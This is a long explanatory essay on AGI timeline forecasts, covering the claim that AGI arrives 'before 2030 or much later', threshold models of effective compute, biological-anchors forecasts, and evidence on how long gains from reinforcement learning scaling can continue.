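# AGI before 2030 or much later: how the forecast depends on reinforcement learning gains and compute growth

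## What does it mean to forecast AGI "this decade or much later"?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all cognitive work at least as well as people. Nobody knows when it will arrive, if it ever does, so careful forecasters give a probability for each possible year instead of naming a date. Together these probabilities form a timeline distribution, and the probability for a single year is called its annual probability. Several well-known forecasters think the annual probability of AGI is high until about 2030, then drops and stays low for many years. They reason that AI progress depends on inputs such as money, chips, electricity and researchers, which cannot keep growing at today's pace much past the end of the decade. If AGI hasn't arrived by the time that growth slows, progress will be slower too, and AGI could take many more years.

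### Same median, different forecast

Suppose three forecasters, writing at the end of 2026, all think AGI is as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2036. That date is their median. They can still disagree about almost everything else, as these invented numbers show:

| Forecast | 2027–2029 | 2030–2036 | 2037–2046 | After 2046, or never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This decade or much later | 36% (12% a year) | 14% (2% a year) | 20% (2% a year) | 30% |
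| Even spread | 15% (5% a year) | 35% (5% a year) | 50% (5% a year) | 0% |
| Single late peak | 3% (1% a year) | 47% (about 7% a year) | 47% (about 5% a year) | 3% |

The three forecasts have the same median, 2036, but their probabilities of AGI within the next three years are 36%, 15% and 3%. For a government deciding what to prepare for now, those probabilities are probably more useful than the median.

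The median in the top row is also sensitive to small changes in the forecast, because each year around it holds only 2% of the probability. If that forecaster moves 6 percentage points from before 2030 to after 2046, the median moves three years later, to 2039. The same change moves the even-spread forecaster's median by little more than one year. If good news about AI leads the top-row forecaster to add 14 points before 2030, the median moves from 2036 to 2029, which will look like a complete change of mind to anyone following only the median.

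Annual probabilities can also mislead, since they can fall just because earlier years have used up most of the total. Someone who gives AGI a constant 12% chance of arriving in any year that begins without it will assign 12% to 2027, about 10.6% to 2028 and only about 3.8% to 2036, even though that forecast assumes no slowdown. "This decade or much later" makes the stronger claim that the chance of AGI arriving in a year that begins without it also falls. In the top row, that chance is about 16% for 2029 (12 points of the 76 that remain) and about 3% for 2030.

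Real forecasts are less stark. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces Daniel Kokotajlo's probability distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, considers 2028 the most likely single year, yet he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and he leaves at least a 10% chance that it comes after 2050. Ord splits the distribution by US presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after that. The average annual probability therefore falls from about 9% to about 3% in January 2033, but much of that fall occurs because AGI may already have arrived by then. The yearly chance, given that AGI has not yet come, falls less sharply, from roughly 15% in the term that starts in 2029 to 10% in the term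 that starts in 2033.

Ord's median, for a different threshold, is 2038, but he gives about a one in five chance that it will be reached in the next five years. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an August 2026 interview, he cannot rule out even the next nine months. Ord thinks everyone should hold a broad distribution with a long tail of later dates, mainly because well-informed people disagree so much. That reason would hold even if computing power could grow at today's rate forever, so someone can forecast a long tail without accepting the argument about inputs.

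### What would have to arrive, and what drives it

Forecasters define AGI differently. Kokotajlo means AI as capable as the top human experts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who once worked at OpenAI, means a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, and he allows that robotics might lag behind. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has given dates for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does, in any white-collar work. Ord mostly avoids the term and forecasts "transformative AI", loosely AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. A system could meet Aschenbrenner's definition but not Patel's, since writing excellent research code does not require learning an employer's preferences over six months. Two people can therefore expect much the same future but give different dates for AGI, and whether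 a forecast of "AGI before 2030" comes true can depend on the definition.

Companies build today's leading models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Earlier RL relied on human raters, who picked the most helpful of several answers. Newer RL relies mostly on tasks that a computer can check. For example, the model writes out a chain of reasoning to solve a mathematics problem, and if the final answer is right, the procedure makes that kind of reasoning more likely. The procedure repeats this many times.

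This began to work well in 2024, when OpenAI applied it to a chatbot model, GPT-4o, and produced o1, its first "reasoning model". In *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, March 2025, revised October 2026), Benjamin Todd compares models' scores on a set of science questions that mostly only people with a doctorate in the field can answer. GPT-4 did slightly better than guessing in 2023, while o1 scored 70%, about level with the specialists.

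Both stages consume training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Todd estimates that training compute grows more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms also make each calculation about three times as effective every year. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency, therefore grows about twelvefold a year on these figures. That is slightly more than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), the unit used in most of this debate.

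Effective compute measures the inputs to AI progress, and to measure the resulting capabilities forecasters rely heavily on the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At a 50% success rate, GPT-2 managed tasks of a few seconds and GPT-4 tasks of a few minutes. By September 2026 the best models had passed 16 hours and exceeded METR's original scale, but at an 80% success rate they managed only about three hours. The tasks come from software, machine-learning engineering and cybersecurity, so a long horizon does not mean that a model can do most office jobs.

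RL enters the timelines debate mainly through this measure. According to 80,000 Hours, the time horizon doubled about every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since reasoning training arrived. That raises its yearly growth from about 3.3-fold to about 8-fold. The timing is consistent with RL causing the acceleration, but it doesn't show how much of it RL caused, because spending and computing power were also rising quickly in those years.

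### Where the claim came from

The researcher Carl Shulman gave this reasoning on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, before the slogan existed. He called the present "a period with a very elevated chance of AI per year", because developers were moving through orders of magnitude of compute much faster than they had for most of the field's history. Someone who has little idea how much compute AGI needs, and who spreads their belief evenly over the plausible amounts, has to assign a high probability to AGI arriving in the years when developers cross many of those amounts. Shulman, whose calculation did not involve RL, expected the scale-up of the following ten years or so to cover about half of the remaining distance.

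Aschenbrenner (2024) titled an addendum to *Situational Awareness* "It's this decade or bust". He wrote that he had once distrusted short timelines because it seemed unreasonable to put so much probability on one decade. He changed his mind when he decided that he should be uncertain over orders of magnitude of effective compute rather than over years. He estimated that effective compute would grow by about five orders of magnitude in four years and more than ten over the decade. Under Moore's law, the long trend of improvement in computer chips, the gain was 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade at its best.

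Aschenbrenner expected three sources of rapid progress to run out. Companies could raise spending to perhaps $100 billion or $1 trillion for a single computing cluster, but after that it could grow little faster than the economy. Chip designers had made large gains by specialising their chips for AI, which they could do only once. Algorithmic progress would slow once most of the talented scientists and engineers were already working on AI, though he called this the hardest part to predict. He accepted that reasonable people could disagree about the median forecast, but he insisted that the mode, the single most likely year, should fall late in this decade or thereabouts.

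The addendum does not mention RL. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Aschenbrenner suggested that "a small amount of RL" might teach models to correct their errors and make plans. This was a few months before o1, and he treated RL as one of several ways to bring out abilities that a pretrained model mostly already had.

By the time Todd published the first version of his article, in March 2025, RL had moved to the front. He listed it among four drivers of progress, next to larger pretraining runs, longer thinking time and software that lets a model act as an agent, and he thought it had a long way still to go. When he came to explain why the years to about 2030 were crucial, however, his bottlenecks were money, electricity, chip production and the supply of researchers. RL was a reason for expecting fast progress before the slowdown, and its exhaustion was no part of the reason for the slowdown.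 In the revision of October 2026 he worries less about money, since AI revenue might pay for the next round of growth, and more about the capacity to make chips. He also describes three possible futures where he once had two, adding a middle path in which progress slows after 2029 but AI arrives in the early 2030s anyway. (He puts very roughly 40% on the fastest of them.)

In *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued that funding could not keep growing at its current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that the supply of natural text for pretraining would run out at around the same time. By his arithmetic, repeating this decade's growth in compute would then take until about 2050. RL might still keep progress going, but he doubted it would. He thought reasoning training might mostly draw out abilities that the pretrained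 model already has, in which case pretraining would limit what RL could achieve. If RL failed to create new and sufficiently general abilities, and pretraining at 2030 levels also fell short, AGI might take decades more. He expected the question about RL to be mostly settled by 2028.

One commenter on the post agreed that compute growth would slow but expected the effect on progress to appear later. Companies need time to learn how to use a bigger cluster, the commenter argued, so if compute growth slows sharply by 2029, progress might not look much slower until 2031 or 2032. On that view, the annual probability of AGI drops a couple of years after compute growth slows, and "this decade" is a slightly early cutoff.

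A few weeks after Nesov, Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, called AGI timelines "very lognormal" and repeated the slogan, admitting that "bust" really meant a lower probability per year. He wrote that training compute could not keep growing fourfold a year past 2030, because chips, power or the share of the economy that goes into training would limit it. Progress would then have to come mostly from algorithms, where researchers would already have made the easy discoveries. He discusses RL separately from this argument, doubting that it can give models the on-the-job learning that makes human employees valuable.

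In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Plotted against years, the probability rises fast, peaks early and falls slowly. If the median wait is *m* years and the bell curve has standard deviation *σ*, the peak comes after *m* × e^(−σ²) years, so of two forecasts with the same median, the wider one peaks sooner. For example, with a median wait of seven years and *σ* = 1, the peak comes after about two and a half years, and the chance of AGI within three years is 20%. With the same median and *σ* = 0.5, the peak comes after about five and a half years, and the chance within three years is less than 5%.

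Patel gave no value for *σ*. A lognormal curve declines smoothly, so the word "lognormal" suits his long tail better than his statement that the yearly probability "craters" after 2030. His even-odds date for AI that learns on the job was 2032, which is after he expected the yearly probability to fall. This is consistent, for the same reason that the top row of the table can have its median in 2036, but it means that Patel was not predicting AGI this decade, even though he wrote "this decade or bust".

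These are not five independent findings. Aschenbrenner thanks both Shulman and Patel in his acknowledgements, Todd recommends Aschenbrenner's chapter to his readers, and Patel reproduced Todd's illustrative curve as a fair picture of his own uncertainty, as Ord points out in the Forethought essay. Nesov did his own calculations on chips and costs, but the rest is closer to one argument with several advocates. The strength of that argument depends much more on its premises than on how many people repeat it.

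### Three premises

The version of the argument that gives RL the most weight depends on three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two are true.

RL's unusually fast gains have to end, partly because of how much training compute RL already uses. In 2024 it used a tiny fraction, so developers could multiply it many times over without waiting for the total to grow. It now uses the majority, according to 80,000 Hours, and from here it can grow only about as fast as the total. The RL runway, meaning how long the fast gains can still last, depends on more than compute, since Todd also credits much recent progress to better training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise.

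Compute growth has to slow. A compute slowdown here means a lasting fall in the yearly growth rate of the computing power used to develop AI, though the amount would keep rising. Nesov dated the change to the last years of this decade, Todd expects the decisive period between 2028 and 2032, and Aschenbrenner placed the start of the "slow slog" after the early 2030s. These differences of a few years matter a good deal to a claim about what happens before 2030.

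Progress also has to depend on these two inputs strongly enough that it slows when they do, with nothing else taking over. Todd gives a reason to doubt that it does. Each time one driver seemed to be running out, as pretraining did in 2024, another appeared, and he expects at least one more by 2030. But he thinks researchers keep finding new drivers because their computing power and talent pool keep growing. If he is right about that, a compute slowdown would also delay whatever comes after RL.

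## Why would slower growth in inputs shift probability to much later years?

Shulman and Aschenbrenner assumed that AGI becomes possible at some unknown level of effective compute. If growth slows, developers pass through fewer of the plausible levels each year, so some of the probability of reaching AGI moves to later years. Writing this argument as a formula shows when the conclusion doesn't follow.

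### The threshold model

Let *x*(*t*) be the base-10 logarithm of the effective compute that developers have reached by year *t*, counted from the end of 2026. When *x* = 3, they have a thousand times as much as they started with. Let *x*′(*t*) be the speed of progress, in orders of magnitude per year. Let *F*(*x*) be the forecaster's probability that AGI requires level *x* or less. Since AGI arrives when developers reach the required level,

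*P*(arrival by *t*) = *F*(*x*(*t*)).

Let *f* be the density of *F*, meaning how much probability the forecaster puts on each order of magnitude near a given level. By the chain rule,

probability per year = *f*(*x*(*t*)) × *x*′(*t*).

This is the probability per order of magnitude times the orders of magnitude covered per year. A slowdown reduces only the second factor, *x*′. It doesn't change the forecaster's beliefs about what AGI requires, so any probability removed from the early 2030s must move to later years.

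The required level needs a careful definition because better algorithms reduce the physical computing that any task takes. In a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson assumed that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 ideas and algorithms, if experts had roughly two to five years to experiment with it. Later improvements in algorithms then count as extra effective compute. Gains from RL can enter the model in the same way, so *x* goes up if a new training method gets more ability out of the same number of calculations.

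### A toy example

Suppose progress runs at 1.0 order of magnitude a year until the end of 2029 and 0.25 a year after that. The first rate matches Aschenbrenner's estimate of about half an order of magnitude a year from compute and the same from algorithms. The second is only an illustration.

If *f* is flat, with 10% on each of the next ten orders of magnitude, the annual probability of AGI is 10% from 2027 through 2029. It drops to 2.5% in 2030 because *x*′ immediately falls to a quarter of its earlier value. The chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is 30%. The remaining seven orders of magnitude take 28 years instead of seven, until the end of 2057. The median moves from the end of 2031 to the end of 2037.

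The chance of AGI before 2030 is 30% with or without the slowdown. The "this decade" part of the slogan therefore depends on how much probability *f* puts on the levels developers will reach by 2030, while the "much later" part depends on the slowdown.

*f* could also be a bell curve centred five orders of magnitude ahead, with a standard deviation of two and the small part below today's level left out, since AGI hasn't arrived. The annual probability then climbs from 2% in 2027 to 9% in 2029 and drops to 3% in 2030. It rises again because developers are still moving, though more slowly, towards the levels that the forecaster considers most likely. It reaches a second peak of 5% in 2037 and 2038, when they pass the centre of the curve.

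A second peak appears whenever the slowdown comes before developers reach the centre of the bell curve. With a fourfold slowdown, the later peak is taller if the centre is more than about 1.67 standard deviations away when growth slows (in general √(2 ln *k*), for a slowdown by a factor of *k*). A forecaster who thinks the centre will be that far away should call the late 2030s more likely than the late 2020s, which is nearly the opposite of the slogan.

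### When the "much later" part fails

The table compares those two cases with three in which little or no long tail remains.

| Beliefs about the required level | Slowdown | By end of 2029 | 2030–2039 | After 2039 | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat over ten orders of magnitude | Sudden | 30% | 25% | 45% | End of 2037 |
| Bell curve, centre 5, standard deviation 2 | Sudden | 15% | 44% | 40% | Early 2038 |
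| Flat over ten orders of magnitude | Spread over ten years | 30% | 62.5% | 7.5% | Early 2032 |
| Bell curve, centre 2, standard deviation 1 | Sudden | 84% | 16% | Under 0.1% | Early 2029 |
| Bell curve, centre 5, standard deviation 0.5 | Sudden | Under 0.1% | 84% | 16% | End of 2037 |

In the third row, the speed of progress falls linearly from 1.0 at the start of 2030 to 0.25 at the start of 2040. Developers still cover more than six orders of magnitude in that decade, so most of the probability falls in the 2030s. With the wider bell curve, the annual probability would keep rising until 2031. In general, it rises as long as *f* grows by a larger percentage each year than *x*′ shrinks.

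Uncertainty about when the slowdown starts also makes the drop in annual probability more gradual, but the tail remains. Suppose the slowdown is sudden but equally likely to start in any year from 2028 to 2033. With a flat *f*, the annual probability then falls gradually from 10% in 2027 to 2.5% in 2033, with no sharp drop at 2030. Forecasters disagree about the start date by at least that much, so a sharp break at the end of 2029 in anyone's real forecast would be suspicious.

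The fourth row shows a forecaster who thinks the required level is just ahead. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, this forecaster still expects it soon, and 98% of the probability falls before the end of 2033. The last row shows narrow uncertainty about a level further away. At the slower speed, each order of magnitude takes four years, so a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude is only two years. This forecaster is about 95% confident that AGI will arrive between 2034 and 2041, and has no reason to say either "this decade" or "much later".

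The claim that AGI will arrive "before 2030 or much later" holds only if growth in inputs slows suddenly enough and the level of inputs AGI requires is very uncertain, with a good share of the probability on levels that could be reached by 2030.

### One peak or two?

The lognormal distribution Patel chose in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay has one early peak but no sharp drop in 2030. With a median wait of seven years and *σ* = 1, it puts the probability that AGI arrives in 2029 at 9.3% and in 2030 at 8.9%. The chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already rises from 10.4% in 2029 to 11.2% in 2030.

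The threshold model produces a lognormal curve exactly if *f* is a bell curve and *x* grows with the logarithm of the elapsed time. Progress then slows from the first day, with its speed halving each time the elapsed time doubles, and there is no particular change in 2030.

A forecast that mixes two scenarios can have two peaks. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that current methods lead to AGI around 2030 (standard deviation 1.5 years) and a 60% chance that AGI needs something new and arrives around 2045 (standard deviation six years). The annual probability is then about 11% in 2030, 1% in the mid-2030s and 4% in 2045. But two bell curves of equal weight and width merge into a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Someone who gives even odds to 2030 and 2045, with a standard deviation of ten years around each, gets one peak between them.

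The verbal claim requires one early peak, a bend in the curve where growth slows, and a long tail. A second peak would require some reason to expect AGI around a particular later time, but Patel described the slower branch as a fairly normal world into the 2030s or even the 2040s, without favouring a later date. The flat-*f* example therefore fits the claim better than either a lognormal, which has no such bend, or a two-peaked mixture.

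### Older forecasts that use the same logic

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train "transformative AI", which she defined as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She had no direct way to find how much compute this would take, so she made several guesses from biology and combined them into one distribution. The table gives her weights, with medians from a later summary by the research organisation Epoch AI.

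| Guess about the compute required, with 2020 algorithms | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As much as a human brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-scale network, feedback within minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-scale network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-scale network, feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
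| As much as all nervous systems performed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | none given | 10% |

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, so *F* is very wide. Cotra set the probability to about zero below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest training run she considered, because developers had already tried those levels. She also reduced it between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, reasoning that companies would have noticed if so little were enough. For the last 10%, she assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century.

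Epoch AI's 2023 model, the Direct Approach, used a scaling law instead of biology. This is a formula that relates a language model's prediction errors to its size and the amount of data it has learned from. As the errors shrink, a judge needs to read more text to tell the language model's writing from a human expert's. The Direct Approach estimates how much compute it would take before a judge could not tell them apart even from a text as long as a scientific paper. Epoch AI treated the estimate as a rough upper limit, since it may be possible to reach the same ability with less compute, and shifted its distribution towards lower values.

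It then simulated many possible futures and counted those in which effective compute had passed the requirement by each year. Spending on a training run could not exceed a fixed share of the world economy, with a median of about 0.14% (roughly $165 billion in 2023). Once spending neared this ceiling, it could grow only as fast as the economy. Algorithmic progress had a ceiling too, so growth in effective compute eventually slowed in the simulation.

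Matthew Barnett gave a personal forecast in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023). He centred his estimate of the compute required on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude, and allowed for regulation and other delays. His most likely year was 2029, but his median was 2045.

| Forecast of transformative AI | Before about 2030 | 2030–2049 | 2050–2099 | Later or never |
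| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 39% | 31% | 22% |
| Direct Approach, 2023 | 57% | 28% | 6% | 9% |
| Barnett, 2023 | 18% | 36% | 24% | 22% |

Only the Direct Approach simulation fits the pattern of "this decade or much later". Its median is 2029, but its 90th percentile is 2084. After 2030, the probability it assigns to each year averages 1.4% until mid-century and about 0.1% after that. Cotra's forecast also has a long tail, but it assigns little probability to this decade. Epoch AI warned that the Direct Approach output was not its considered view, and that models of this kind can overstate the chance of very long waits because they extend past trends without letting AI itself speed up the economy or research. Epoch AI also reported that in Davidson's model, switching off the effects of partial automation delays full automation from about 2040 to 2053.

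The results are also very sensitive to *x*(*t*). In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to predict hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. When Hadshar and the institute put those predictions into Cotra's model without changing the required levels, the chance of having enough compute was 35% by 2070, compared with about 46% by 2050 using Cotra's own inputs.

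Cotra underestimated how fast inputs would grow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while she had expected 3.6-fold. Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. When another analyst put the higher rate into Davidson's version of the model, the central date moved from 2043 to 2030.

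### Does any amount of compute mark AGI?

The main objection to this tradition is that AGI may not have a required level of compute that anyone can estimate. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Alexander summarises the objection by comparing AGI to the aeroplane. People could not build a working aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920, and a steady trend in the efficiency of known designs would have been a poor guide to when that would happen. Similarly, a new idea might make the calculated compute requirement irrelevant, or developers might have all the compute they need and still lack the idea.

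Holden Karnofsky accepted much of this. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he wrote that compute probably isn't the only obstacle and that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI in the way the model assumes. He used the model only to set rough limits. He reasoned that by 2060, developers should be able to afford some of the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and will have had 40 years to work on the other obstacles. He therefore gave transformative AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and at least a 10% chance by 2036.

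As of 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky described had appeared, and that progress had been fairly smooth and measurable. This supports using effective compute to measure progress, but it can't show that a particular level is enough for AGI.

Karnofsky's reply is a good defence of broad statements about the century, but "this decade or much later" is a claim about how the probability changes from one year to the next, and rough limits can't establish that. The drop in annual probability is smaller if AGI might depend on a missing idea. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to the flat threshold example and to a missing idea that has a 5% chance of being found in each of the next 20 years, regardless of compute. The annual probability then halves, from 7.5% in 2029 to 3.75% in 2030, whereas under the threshold alone it falls to a quarter of its 2029 level.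 The drop would be larger than a half if finding the idea also takes a lot of compute, which Barnett thought plausible because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

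## How long can reinforcement learning keep delivering fast gains?

Three things could end the unusually fast gains from RL. RL could take up so much of the training compute that RL compute can no longer grow faster than the total. Performance could flatten as developers add more RL compute. Or developers could run short of suitable tasks for models to practise on. These limits could arrive at different times. RL compute has probably already lost its room for very fast growth, but there is much less evidence about when performance will flatten or tasks will run short.

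### RL's share of training compute

In May 2025, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated how long developers could keep multiplying their RL compute. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1 and said o3 used ten times as much training compute. He thought this almost certainly referred to compute for reasoning training alone. OpenAI's chart showed the earliest version of o1 scoring around 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. He reasoned that a model could hardly have scored that well if the figure included pretraining.

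The chart has no absolute numbers, so Josh You looked at DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with benchmark scores close to o1's, whose Chinese developer had published much more about its training. Ege Erdil, also writing for Epoch AI, had estimated that R1's RL training used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, roughly 20% as much as pretraining the base model. The largest training runs by then exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. RL compute could therefore keep growing tenfold every three to five months for only about a year before it reached the scale of those runs. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Josh You expected this slowdown by 2026 and wrote that progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards.

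All of these are growth rates of compute. Some press coverage presented the tenfold figure as growth in performance, which You never claimed. TechRepublic also headlined its article *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst*, although You wrote only that progress may slow.

You's starting point of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1's RL training looks too high, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that RL for R1-Zero, a sister model, took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 3.75% of pretraining compute. Even at peak 16-bit speed, that is only about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that RL runs reach only 5–20% of peak. The comparison is inexact because R1 and R1-Zero are separate models.

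The gap between 6 × 10²³ and 10²⁶ is a factor of about 170. RL growing at You's rates would close it in 8 to 15 months, allowing for growth in the total. If the gap were ten times wider, closing it would take another four to seven months, which would barely change the conclusion.

Benjamin Todd writes for 80,000 Hours that RL now uses a majority of training compute. He gives no source, and most developers keep these numbers secret, but there is some firmer evidence. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that RL had used about as much compute as pretraining. Toby Ord, who drew attention to the chart that October, thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing company Digital Applied, reports that the coding software company Cursor disclosed using more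 compute for RL than for pretraining in its Composer 1.5 model. That is second-hand evidence about one specialised model. I think Todd is probably right, but I would not be surprised if one of the largest developers were an exception.

RL's share also depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or chip time, and Todd does not say which he means. RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so it takes a larger share of chip time than of FLOP. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's assumptions, a model that used equal FLOP for pretraining and RL would spend two-thirds of its chip time on RL.

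If RL already uses half of the training compute, taking all of pretraining's share would only double RL compute. At the pace from o1 to o3, that doubling would take about five weeks. Developers could also move some compute from experiments into RL, since Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it examined. But Josh You pointed out that developers may need many experiments to discover which problems and reward methods work, which could limit how much compute they can move.

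### What more RL compute buys

RL compute can still grow fourfold a year for as long as total compute does. The benefit of that growth depends on the returns to RL compute, which Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* from charts OpenAI had published.

When OpenAI launched o1, it published two graphs of the model's AIME scores, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute, the compute a model uses while answering a question. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so Ord calculated that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart for o1 and o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased by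 a factor of 10,000.

He then converted this into pretraining terms. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies had found that matching the gain from 100 times more training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so matching one GPT step would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

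Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold, while total training compute had at most doubled, because RL started from almost nothing. Another millionfold increase would multiply nearly the whole training cost. Starting from Grok 4, it would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and running them on five years of the world's electricity. In October 2025, Ord expected one more cheap tenfold increase. In a November version of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL.

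Those jumps would now be slow. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months and a hundredfold increase about 40. Counting from November 2025, those increases would be complete in mid-2027 and early 2029. By Ord's estimate, a year of fourfold growth in RL compute gives about the same improvement as letting the model think twice as long. A year of growth at the pace from o1 to o3 would have given about the same improvement as letting it think 30 times as long.

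The millionfold estimate is fragile, though, because the slopes of the lines enter it as exponents. If the RL line were two-thirds as steep as the inference line instead of half, a GPT-sized step would take about 30,000 times more RL. If the lines were equally steep, it would take 1,000 times more. Ord's RL training curves came from one company and covered versions of one mathematics competition. He also compared o3 with GPT-5 on other benchmarks, and the results fit his rule if GPT-5 used ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI has not said whether it did. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* objects that the data on RL scaling are thin, and that developers have probably made RL much more efficient since o1 and o3. Ord's charts can't capture improvements made after them, which would produce larger gains from the same compute.

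Readers also challenged Ord's view that pretraining had stalled. One cited Vladimir Nesov's calculations to argue that pretraining was held back only by the lack of much larger clusters, due in 2028 to 2030, and that the RL scale-up of 2025–2027 was the one-time boost. Ord replied that he disagreed with Nesov less than it seemed, and accepted that the scaling laws for pretraining might still hold. But he wrote that developers had slowed the growth of pretraining compute from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold, and he thought each tenfold increase now brought less practical benefit. Their dispute is mostly about pretraining, since both sides expected the cheap part of the RL scale-up to end within a few years.

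### S-curves with movable ceilings

Khatri and colleagues ran the first large systematic study of how performance rises with RL compute, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured success on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*).

Here *R*(*C*) is the success rate after RL compute *C*, *R*₀ is the starting rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. In one set of runs with their best recipe, *B* was about 2. At that value, a model has made 10% of its possible gain at a third of *C*ₘ, 90% at three times *C*ₘ and 99% at ten times. Most of the improvement therefore comes within a tenfold increase in compute, and further compute adds almost nothing.

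The fitted curves predicted later performance well. In the largest run, which trained a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely forecast performance at 100,000. If frontier training behaved like one such run, fast gains would end soon, and developers could foresee when.

But the formula describes a fixed model with fixed training data, and the researchers raised the ceiling by changing the training setup or the model. Calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 under one recipe. Longer chains of reasoning and larger batches of problems also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Developers can therefore keep making gains by moving to a higher S-curve, and how long the gains continue depends on how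 often they find a way to do so.

The ceiling on these gains is also hard to estimate. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can estimate it reliably from runs that stop before the curve flattens. Their own runs fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute over the range they studied, so each tenfold increase in compute added the same gain.

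Researchers used chess to study the whole training process on a small scale. They pretrained models on human games, showed them examples of reasoning about positions, and then applied RL on puzzles with known solutions. Models with more pretraining performed better at the start of RL and improved faster during it. As the total training budget grew, the best share to allocate to RL also grew, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, showed the same benefit from longer pretraining.

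This is evidence that better pretraining could prolong the gains from RL, since it makes further RL more productive. It also supports Nesov's suspicion that pretraining limits what RL can achieve. However, these chess models are far smaller and narrower than GPT-5, and *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that few studies of RL scaling exist.

### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

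If RL only helps a model use abilities it already has, the gains from RL should end once the model uses those abilities reliably. Researchers test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 measures what the model usually gets right, and pass@*k* with a large *k* measures what it can get right occasionally.

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL makes models more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, but that the original models solve as many problems or more when both are allowed many attempts at each. They concluded that RL mostly sharpens reasoning that the original model could already produce. "ProRL", a paper from the same year, however, reported that training a small model for much longer on varied tasks produced solution strategies beyond those of the original model.

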